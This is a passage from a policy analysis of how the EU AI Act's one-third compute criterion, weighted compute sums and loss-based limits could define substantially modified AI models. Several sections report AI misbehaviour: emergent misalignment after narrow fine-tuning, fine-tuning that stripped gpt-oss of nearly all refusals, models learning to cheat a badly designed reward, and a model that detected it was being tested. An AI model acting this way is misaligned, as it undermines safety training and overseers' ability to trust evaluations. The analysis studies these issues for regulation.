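The two methods can give different results. If these two models succeed equally often at every level of difficulty, their capability profiles are identical and the L1 distance is 0, even though they differ on a tenth of the questions. A modified model might also answer all the easier questions as before but solve many more at the next level of difficulty, which would change its profile considerably while most of its answers stayed the same.

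Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can perform. Testers could also use the same results to decide whether a model is general-purpose. CAPA depends more on the choice of questions, which makes it better for detecting a change in one field. The study sets no threshold for either measure, because deciding how much change should make a model new is a policy question.

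A capability profile also misses changes in what a model tends to do. A model could keep all its abilities but become much more likely to help with something dangerous. The study suggests adding a profile of such tendencies but leaves this for later work.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* raises the more basic objection that proposals of this kind test for a modification without first defining the model. For instance, new instructions in a prompt can change the answers without changing any weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues deal with part of this problem by treating prompts, added tools and ways of choosing among several answers as outside the model. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping a copy of the original model so that testers can run the same prompts on both versions and check whether a harmful output comes from the modification.

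### What compute can and cannot stand in for

Extensive testing is slow and expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies, simpler quantities that might predict how much the model has changed. Their table covers the cost of the modification, the compute it used, the amount and variety of data, and the modification's strength, such as how many parameters it changed.

The table lists compute as a suitable proxy for fine-tuning, distillation, pruning (removing parts of the model) and unlearning (training a model to lose certain knowledge). For quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, the only suitable proxy listed is the strength of the alteration. A company could quantise a model so heavily that it performed much worse, and the modification's share under the one-third criterion would still be close to zero.

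Even for fine-tuning, the same amount of compute can have different effects. Some methods update every weight, while less demanding ones train only a small set of added weights. Adding skills or knowledge to a model is also much harder than removing them, so a threshold suited to companies that add skills will be too high for those that remove something.

The study concludes that choosing a proxy threshold requires experiments, and it outlines how to run them. Researchers would take one method of modification, vary its strength systematically, apply it to several models and measure how much each model's capability profile changed. If compute or another proxy predicted the amount of change well enough, regulators could convert a limit on behavioural change into a limit on that proxy. The study suggests starting with the most popular modification methods.

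Such experiments would be expensive at the scale that matters most. For an original model of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, one modification at the one-third threshold takes 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $1 million at late-2024 prices. The protocol needs many such runs. Researchers would probably use smaller models, and would then have to show that the results also hold for large ones.

### Large gains from small additions

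Earlier research gives reason to doubt that small modifications have small effects. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) collected published results on techniques that improve a finished model. To compare the techniques, they estimated each one's compute-equivalent gain, which is 5 if the improved model performs as well as an unimproved one trained with five times as much compute.

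One of their examples is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it outperformed GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and had used about 20 times as much training compute. Fine-tuning therefore improved Toolformer's results on these tests as much as increasing its training compute more than 20-fold would have, but it took only about 0.1% of the compute used for pretraining.

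If a company continues the original training with a third more compute, the resulting model has used 1.33 times as much compute as the original, so its compute-equivalent gain is about 1.33 at most. The one-third criterion counts this as a significant change, but it would not count Toolformer's fine-tuning, which had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 20 on some tests.

The comparison overstates the problem somewhat, because extra pretraining usually improves a model on many tasks, while these techniques often help with only a few. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. But most of the gains they found were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and none of the techniques needed more than about 10% of the original training compute.

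The figures are from 2023, but later reasoning models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares OpenAI's o1, the first of these models, with GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute to match o1 on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, but the reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

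| Modification | Share of original compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: learning to use a web browser | about 0.01% | over 13 on one question-answering test |
| Toolformer: learning to use several tools | about 0.1% | over 20 on some tests |
| InstructGPT: learning to follow instructions | about 0.31% | over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many other language tests |
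| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science data | about 10% | about 5 in science and technology; over 67 in mathematics |
| o1: reasoning training | probably under 20% | about 9 on GPQA |

If an outside company had turned GPT-4o into o1, the computation it used would have been below the one-third threshold, even though the result would have been a new kind of model. The improvement was also fairly broad. When Epoch AI compared several pairs of models with and without reasoning training, only about 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no gain.

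Part of this gain comes from letting the model reason for longer before it answers, which takes more compute each time someone uses it. For a similar pair of Anthropic models, Epoch AI attributes the gain about equally to the training and the longer reasoning. If a tenfold gain splits evenly, each part contributes a factor of about three, which is still much more than 1.33. But the estimates are very uncertain, partly because OpenAI has not confirmed which model o1 started from.

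Results also differ between original models. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) gives mathematics scores before and after further training. DeepSeek-Math improved from 46.2% to 52.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 17.5% to 25.0% on the AMC23 test. A Mistral model gained 3.5 percentage points on MATH but stayed at 12.5% on AMC23. The scores do not show how much of the difference is due to compute, but anyone looking for a reliable proxy would have to test it on several original models.

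### Small modifications that change how a model behaves

A modification can also make a model less safe without improving its abilities. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task causes it to behave badly on unrelated questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies models fine-tuned on insecure computer code and finds that the fine-tuning weakens their safety training in unrelated areas as well.

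Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is broad but uneven. Before the narrow fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity as it read the test questions, and they could use this to partly predict how well it would behave on each question afterwards. The outcome therefore depends on the original model as well as on the new training, so compute alone cannot measure it.

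A narrower change can matter just as much. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives a medical example in which a model recommended urgent care in 29.0% of cases before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterwards. Restoring part of the original model's internal activity raised the rate to 22.6%, which supports the view that the fine-tuning caused the drop. Nobody tested intermediate versions, so it is unclear how much of the training was needed to cause the drop, or whether it happened gradually or suddenly. A general capability profile might not show this shift, because the model might still be able to identify urgent symptoms.

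For open models, the main concern is how dangerous others could make them. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained internal versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that further training could remove almost all of the model's refusals while largely preserving its abilities.

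The modified model's dangerous capabilities increased much less. In OpenAI's biology tests, it scored one point higher than the company's closed model o3 on one test and lower on the others. In outside tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's open model R1. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), neither the biology nor the cybersecurity version reached the level the company classifies as high capability.

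These results fit the observation that removing something from a model is easier than adding to it. The modified gpt-oss differed greatly from the original in its refusals but only somewhat in its biological capability. OpenAI was testing its own product, which is a reason for caution. However, Wallace and colleagues may have overstated how much the release added to existing risks, because they compared their modified model with competitors that had not been modified in the same way. The results also apply only to gpt-oss, and further training of a more capable open model could start from a much higher level.

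### When the modification uses more compute than the original

Modifications large enough to meet the criterion used to be rare, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still calls post-training, the refinement that follows pretraining, only "moderately compute-intensive". But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers have shifted from ever larger pretraining runs to training existing models further with large amounts of reinforcement learning.

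SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims, for example, that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base, GPT-4o, and that all its gains over 18 months came from further training. Epoch AI considers it possible that o3 had a newer base, but its *AI software progress* also reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on further training a smaller model. The one-third criterion does not apply to OpenAI's changes to its own models, but it would apply to an outside company that used the same approach.

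Research on how best to divide a compute budget gives mixed results. In experiments with models of 20 to 680 million parameters, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that small budgets should go mostly to pretraining, and that reinforcement learning should get a growing share as the budget increases. In the simplified mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), most of the compute should go to pretraining.

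Both papers concern a developer that pays for every stage of training. A company that starts from an open model gets the pretraining for free and can spend its whole budget on the modification, so it has little reason to stay below any particular share of the original compute. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that most of Composer 2.5's compute went into Cursor's own training. As modifiers' budgets grow, more of them are likely to cross the one-third threshold.

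It is harder to tell how much such a large modification changes a model. Cursor spent about three times the original model's compute on turning Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives scores for both models. On Cursor's own coding benchmark, the score rose from 36.0% to 61.3%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixing in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7%. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% when Cursor tested it but 73.0% according to its developer, so the improvement is either 8.6 points or only 0.7, depending on which score is used.

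Composer 2 has clearly changed, since it also gained more than 10 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. But someone who looked only at SWE-bench Multilingual and used the developer's score might conclude that all this training had achieved almost nothing. All three benchmarks concern software, so they do not show what happened to the model's other abilities. A capability profile would cover more abilities.

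Reinforcement learning may also use a lot of compute for a modest improvement. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* describes an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a model needs about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to improve as much as it would from using 100 times more compute per answer. If that ratio held at every scale, doubling the training would improve the model only as much as using about 1.4 times the compute per answer. A company that increased this training from 20% to 40% of the original model's compute would become a provider, although a customer could get a similar improvement by letting the 20% version reason about 40% longer.

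Epoch AI cautions that the estimate is based on little data, and Cursor's results are more favourable. Some researchers think that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already find. If so, the model's success rate on a single attempt should rise more than its chance of finding at least one correct answer in several attempts. In Cursor's tests, both increased, which suggests that Composer 2 also learned to solve problems that the original model could not.

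### The Commission's defence

The European Commission can reply that compute is only an indication, and the test is whether the model has changed significantly. In principle, that leaves room to correct both kinds of error, because a modification that used little compute can still count as significant, and a company above the one-third threshold could argue that its model has hardly changed.

Such errors would be difficult to correct in practice. The guidelines set out a procedure for contesting a model's systemic-risk classification, but not for disputing whether a modification was significant. A company whose modification used 50% of the original training compute could submit capability profiles of both versions, but it would not know how small the distance between them had to be. If a modification used little compute, the Commission would have to find out about it before it could correct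 the error.

The Commission's other defence is that it designed the criterion mainly for the future and may still revise it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the April 2025 draft was based on the assumption that no downstream modification yet changed systemic risk significantly. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are roughly consistent with this assumption on capabilities, but the loss of refusals is not. Cursor's models support the Commission's prediction that companies would use more compute on modifications, but they don't show that one third is the right threshold.

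A company can also estimate compute before training begins. This advantage matters less for a modifier than for the developer of a new model, because a modifier can test the original model at the start and its own version before release. The modifier could still use compute to predict whether it will become a provider, then check the prediction by measuring the change.

For modifications below one third, the Commission relies largely on the original provider. It argues that the original provider cannot foresee the effects of larger modifications, which suggests that the effects of smaller ones are foreseeable. OpenAI's worst-case tests show that a developer can examine some smaller modifications before release, at least for dangers it already has in mind. But emergent misalignment can affect behaviour far from what the new training covered, and Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that developers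 will soon be able to calculate in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model.

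## Could computation be weighted and added the way hazardous substances are?

The same amount of computation can change one model a great deal and another hardly at all, so lawmakers could count some kinds of training more heavily than others. The Seveso rule does this with substances. At the lower tier, a tonne of chlorine adds five times as much to the sum as a tonne of ammonia. Whether the method would work for computation depends on the assumptions behind the chemical sum.

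### What the chemical sum assumes

Dividing each quantity by its own limit sets the rate at which one substance can replace another without changing the sum. At the lower tier, an operator who removes one tonne of chlorine can bring in five tonnes of ammonia. At the upper tier, the operator can bring in eight. The rate differs because officials chose separate limits for each tier, not because chlorine becomes more poisonous relative to ammonia when a site grows.

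The rule also assumes that each tonne of a substance counts the same, however much is present. The fortieth tonne of ammonia adds 0.02 to the lower-tier sum, just like the first. But the area an accident threatens does not necessarily grow in proportion to the quantity involved. The distance at which an explosion causes a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive's mass, so eight times as much explosive doubles the distance and quadruples the area. Eight small stocks far apart could therefore threaten a larger area than one big stock of the same total weight, although the sum is identical.

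Keeping health, physical and environmental hazards in separate sums makes these simplifications less serious, because only broadly similar hazards are added together. But even within a group, the sum doesn't account for how substances affect one another. A site with 80 tonnes of oxygen and 2,000 tonnes of an ordinary flammable liquid has a lower-tier physical sum of 80/200 + 2,000/5,000 = 0.8. The sum is the same whether the oxygen is next to the liquid or at the other end of the site, even though oxygen makes fires burn much more fiercely.

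These errors are tolerable partly because the sum only determines a site's tier. An upper-tier site's safety report must then cover the actual accident scenarios, including reactions between substances.

### Toxic mixtures and radioactive sources

Regulators use similar arithmetic for poisons. Under the EU's law on classifying chemicals, a company can calculate how toxic a mixture is from its ingredients:

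100/ATE(mixture) = C1/ATE1 + C2/ATE2 + …

C is each ingredient's percentage of the mixture. ATE, the acute toxicity estimate, is roughly the dose that kills half the test animals, so a lower number means a stronger poison. Suppose a mixture contains 10% of a substance with an ATE of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and 40% of another with an ATE of 500, and the rest is harmless. The sum is 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28, which gives the mixture an ATE of about 357. The first substance makes up 10% of the mixture but accounts for 71% of its calculated toxicity.

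For long-term exposure, toxicologists divide the dose of each substance by a dose they consider safe and add the fractions to get a hazard index. Critics point out that addition fits best when the substances harm the body in the same way and differ only in strength. Toxicologists therefore often calculate a separate index for each organ, much as the Seveso rule separates its three groups. Substances can also change each other's effects. Ethanol, itself a poison, can treat methanol poisoning because it slows the conversion of methanol into something more toxic, while isopropyl alcohol makes carbon tetrachloride much more damaging to the liver. A simple sum gets both combinations wrong. The "safe" doses also include safety margins of different sizes, so two substances, each at half its safe dose, may not be equally risky.

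Addition works better for radioactive sources, because one isotope's decay does not depend on what is stored beside it. American security rules set a threshold of 0.3 terabecquerels for cobalt-60 and 1 terabecquerel for caesium-137 (a terabecquerel is a trillion decays per second). A hospital with 0.2 terabecquerels of cobalt-60 and 0.4 of caesium-137 has a sum of 0.2/0.3 + 0.4/1 = 1.07. Because this exceeds 1, the stricter rules apply if someone could reach both sources by breaking through a single barrier.

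The main dispute here is about the thresholds. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office objected that they were based on immediate deaths and injuries from radiation and left out the harm and cost of evacuating a contaminated area. Including those would change the exchange rates between isotopes, since some spread more easily and are harder to clean up. Even where the physics supports adding, somebody has to decide which harm the fractions measure.

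### A weighted sum for training compute

The AI Act's compute total counts each operation either in full or not at all, so its only weights are one and zero. This mattered little when the EU drafted the Act. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* puts pretraining at 90 to 99% of training compute at that time, so almost any reasonable weights for the rest would have given a similar total.

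Reasoning training has changed this. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably turned GPT-4o into o1 with less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. The score rose from 48% to 77% on the science test GPQA Diamond, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems of the MATH test. The same compute spent on more pretraining would have changed the scores very little. Part of the gain comes from o1's longer reasoning, not from the training. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, with about a fifth of the compute used to pretrain its base model.

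A Seveso-style rule would give each kind of training its own limit. The limits in the following illustration are invented: 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning. A developer that used 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and 5 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning would calculate:

(6 × 10^24)/10^25 + (5 × 10^23)/10^24 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

The model crosses the line even though its plain total is 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the Act's threshold of 10^25. The table compares it, as model A, with three other invented models.

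| Model | Pretraining, in 10^24 FLOP | Reinforcement learning, in 10^24 FLOP | Plain total, in 10^24 FLOP | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0.50 | 6.50 | **1.10** |
| B | 9.0 | 0.05 | 9.05 | 0.95 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.95 | 2.95 | **1.15** |
| D | 9.5 | 0.60 | **10.10** | **1.55** |

The plain total covers only model D, while the weighted sum covers A, C and D. With these limits, weighting can only add to the models covered, because no operation counts for less than it does now. A regulator that did not want to cover many more models would also have to raise the pretraining limit. If that limit were 2 × 10^25 FLOP, model A would have a sum of 0.8 and would no longer be covered. Model C would still be covered, with a sum of 1.05, although its training took less than a third of the compute used to train model D.

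### Nobody knows the exchange rate

In the illustration, one operation of reinforcement learning is worth ten operations of pretraining. The published estimates for o1 are compatible with that rate, but also with very different ones. On GPQA, o1 performed like a model with about nine times GPT-4o's training compute. If reasoning training added 20% to the compute, each of its operations was worth about 40 pretraining operations, because 1 + 0.2 × 40 = 9. If it added 10%, each was worth about 80. If longer reasoning explains half of the improvement, reasoning training accounts for only a factor of three, and each of its operations was worth about 10 if it added 20%.

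For a pretraining limit of 10^25 FLOP, the matching limit for reinforcement learning could therefore be from about 1.3 × 10^23 to 10^24. That range comes from one test and one pair of models. Much smaller errors would change the outcome in real cases. If the second limit in the illustration were 2 × 10^24 instead of 10^24, model A's sum would be 0.85, which is below 1.

The type of training is also only a rough guide to its effect. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that used carefully made synthetic data and about 2% of the original compute. Fine-tuning on poor data could use the same amount of compute and bring no improvement, but a single weight for all fine-tuning would count both equally.

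The chemical limits are imperfect too, but they start from properties that a laboratory can test, such as the dose that kills an animal or the temperature at which a liquid gives off flammable vapour. An operator can't change those properties by renaming the substance. If reinforcement learning counted ten times as much as pretraining, a developer would have good reason to make some of it count as pretraining. It could let one model find solutions by reinforcement learning and then train a second model to predict the text of those solutions, which looks much like pretraining. The regulator would need a rule for which weight applies to each step, and a new rule whenever the technique changed.

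### Training stages build on one another

The order in which tanks arrive at a chemical site does not affect the sum, but the value of a training operation depends on what came before it, because each stage starts from the model weights that the previous stage produced.

The illustrative formula gives a sum of 1 to a model with 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning and no pretraining. Such a language model would be almost useless, because a network with random weights almost never produces a correct answer for the training to reward. The same reinforcement learning could greatly improve a strong pretrained model. Multiplying the two amounts might describe this better than adding them, since a product is zero when either part is zero. But calibrating such a formula would take more evidence, and Epoch AI considers even the separate contributions of the stages poorly understood.

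Addition can also overstate a model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues point out that merging two independently trained models adds their compute but does not increase their capabilities in proportion. Merging parallel training branches is standard practice at some companies, and overcounting the compute could discourage a useful technique without improving safety.

### Better algorithms change what an operation buys

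A tonne of chlorine is as poisonous now as it was in 1982, when the first Seveso directive was adopted, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation. These efficiency gains have become a central issue in the debate about how fast companies should develop AI. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss on 4 December 2026. Pretraining loss measures how well a model can compress text before reinforcement learning begins (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), and a lower loss is better.

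According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, Kaplan finds that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that loss is a much better guide to capabilities than total training compute. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that were the most capable at the time. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single training run. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Anthropic.

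The threshold in California and New York is 10^26 FLOP, so a frontier model could stay below it without any deliberate evasion. The European threshold is ten times lower, so the same figures do not show that these models fall outside the EU's rules.

Some methods make large training runs much more efficient but help small ones less. Officials therefore can't just lower all the limits by one factor and keep the exchange rates, as they could if every kind of training became more efficient at the same rate. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token. In this example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. A regulator that tested it only at the small scale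 would treat a run of 10^25 FLOP as equivalent to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of the older kind, when the right figure would be 4 × 10^25.

It is also unclear whether the limits should rise or fall. Erben and colleagues note that more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, while society's growing ability to cope with a given capability and the small number of models an authority can examine are reasons to raise it. One of their suggestions, which needs no exchange rates, is to set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run and raise it whenever a larger run takes place. This would keep attention on the biggest models but miss a smaller one that had matched them through better methods.

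### Effective compute

Some AI companies have tried to correct for algorithmic progress by using effective compute, which is the amount of computation an older reference method would have needed to produce an equally good model. If a new method is twice as efficient as the reference method, a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP counts as 10^25 FLOP.

Several early company safety policies used effective compute to decide when to test a model again for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests whenever effective compute had doubled. Anthropic's 2023 policy set the threshold at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework set it at a sixfold increase. OpenAI's April 2025 revision instead tied testing to planned releases and substantial gains in capability. By late 2026 the companies were debating whether to use loss, the measurement that estimates of effective compute often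 depend on.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that each developer adopt limits based on loss and other measurements. In Kaplan's summary, a company would not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Loss is useful for this purpose because it condenses broad abilities into one number, does not reach a maximum as quickly as ordinary tests do, and is available before reinforcement learning starts. It also reflects improvements in data and algorithms, which do not change a count of operations.

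But loss does not reflect anything that happens in reinforcement learning. The figures 机器之心 takes from the two companies' charts show how misleading this can be. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

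A rule that stopped models at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was clearly more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. A regulator also can't simply convert loss into capability. 机器之心 cites an analysis by the evaluation group METR, which found that OpenAI's loss had fallen several times faster since early 2026 without a comparable acceleration in the capability index.

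Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. Customers do not pay for low loss, so a developer can make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing the last phase of pretraining. It could also move ordinary next-word prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage, or take a smaller pretrained model and train it much harder by reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this last option riskier, since one badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the ones with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and the strongest of the four was also the best at detecting that it was being tested.

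Anthropic has an interest in this argument, because any limit would apply to its own models. But the objection would also apply to weighted compute, because any rule that underweights one kind of training gives developers a reason to do more of it.

Effective compute is most useful inside a company, where researchers can run the comparisons and have no reason to deceive themselves about the result. A regulator would need the company's private data and methods to check the figure. A modifier that downloads somebody else's model usually lacks both, so it would find a third of the original's effective compute much harder to calculate than a third of its FLOP.

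### Adding up everything a developer does

The Seveso sum covers a whole establishment, while the AI Act's sum covers one model. The closest equivalent to an establishment's total would be the total for everything one developer trains, or for all its spending on AI. This would include the training of a large teacher model, which the Commission's rules leave out of the student's count. It would also include failed experiments and data generation, so nobody would have to assign them to particular models. For this reason, Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations as one option.

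New York's original RAISE Act applied its duties only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. This total could make a difference only for distilled models, which had a much lower minimum cost. Any other frontier model had to cost more than $100 million by itself. A company that had distilled three models at $40 million each would have had the duties because it had spent $120 million in total. The amended Act, like California's law, instead uses the revenue of the company and its affiliates to decide which developers have the heaviest duties.

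Money provides a common unit for different activities without comparing their effects on a model. But Erben and colleagues point out that there is no standard for which costs to include, such as salaries or experiments, and that the same money buys about 1.35 times as much computation each year. At that rate, $100 million would buy about 4.5 times as much computation after five years.

More detailed proposals for company-wide totals appeared in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they divide their compute between activities, and announced plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its work in chip-hours, along with the chip type, model and purpose. The company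 would then weight the hours and publish the share that went into making AI more capable. In their example, that share is 66% without a slowdown and 20% with one.

This is a weighted sum of computation, and weights are easier to defend for different chips than for different kinds of training. If one chip performs twice as many operations an hour as another, its hours can count double, and an engineer can check this on the hardware. Deciding which work counts as improving capabilities is the difficult step. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

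Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, observe that counting all of a company's work would be simplest. They prefer a narrower definition so that companies can still use compute for safety research and for serving customers. In doubtful cases they would rather count too much than too little, but they would ignore activities that use very little compute. The Seveso rule's 2% exclusion has a further safeguard, since it also depends on where the small stock is. Small amounts of compute can also have large effects, as fine-tuning shows.

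A developer-wide total is a weak test for dangerous models because capabilities do not add up across models. A company that trains three models with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each has used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in all, but none of the three has the abilities that a single model trained with that total could have. Three tanks of chlorine, by contrast, can all leak in the same accident. As with chemical sites, the better argument for a wide total concerns management, since poor security or careless testing can affect every model a developer has.

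The total would also need a time limit. The operator of a chemical site can leave the Directive's scope by removing stock, but a company can't remove computation it has already performed. A company that used 3 × 10^24 FLOP a year would pass 10^25 in the fourth year, even if it had withdrawn its earlier models. Lawmakers could count only the computation from the past year, or only the computation behind models still in use, but a yearly count would let a company spread one large run over two periods.

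A total for each developer would do little about modified models. A company that fine-tunes a very capable open model may use hardly any compute and have few staff and little revenue, so it would stay below any company-wide limit. If five independent developers modified a model in turn, each would still report only its own share.
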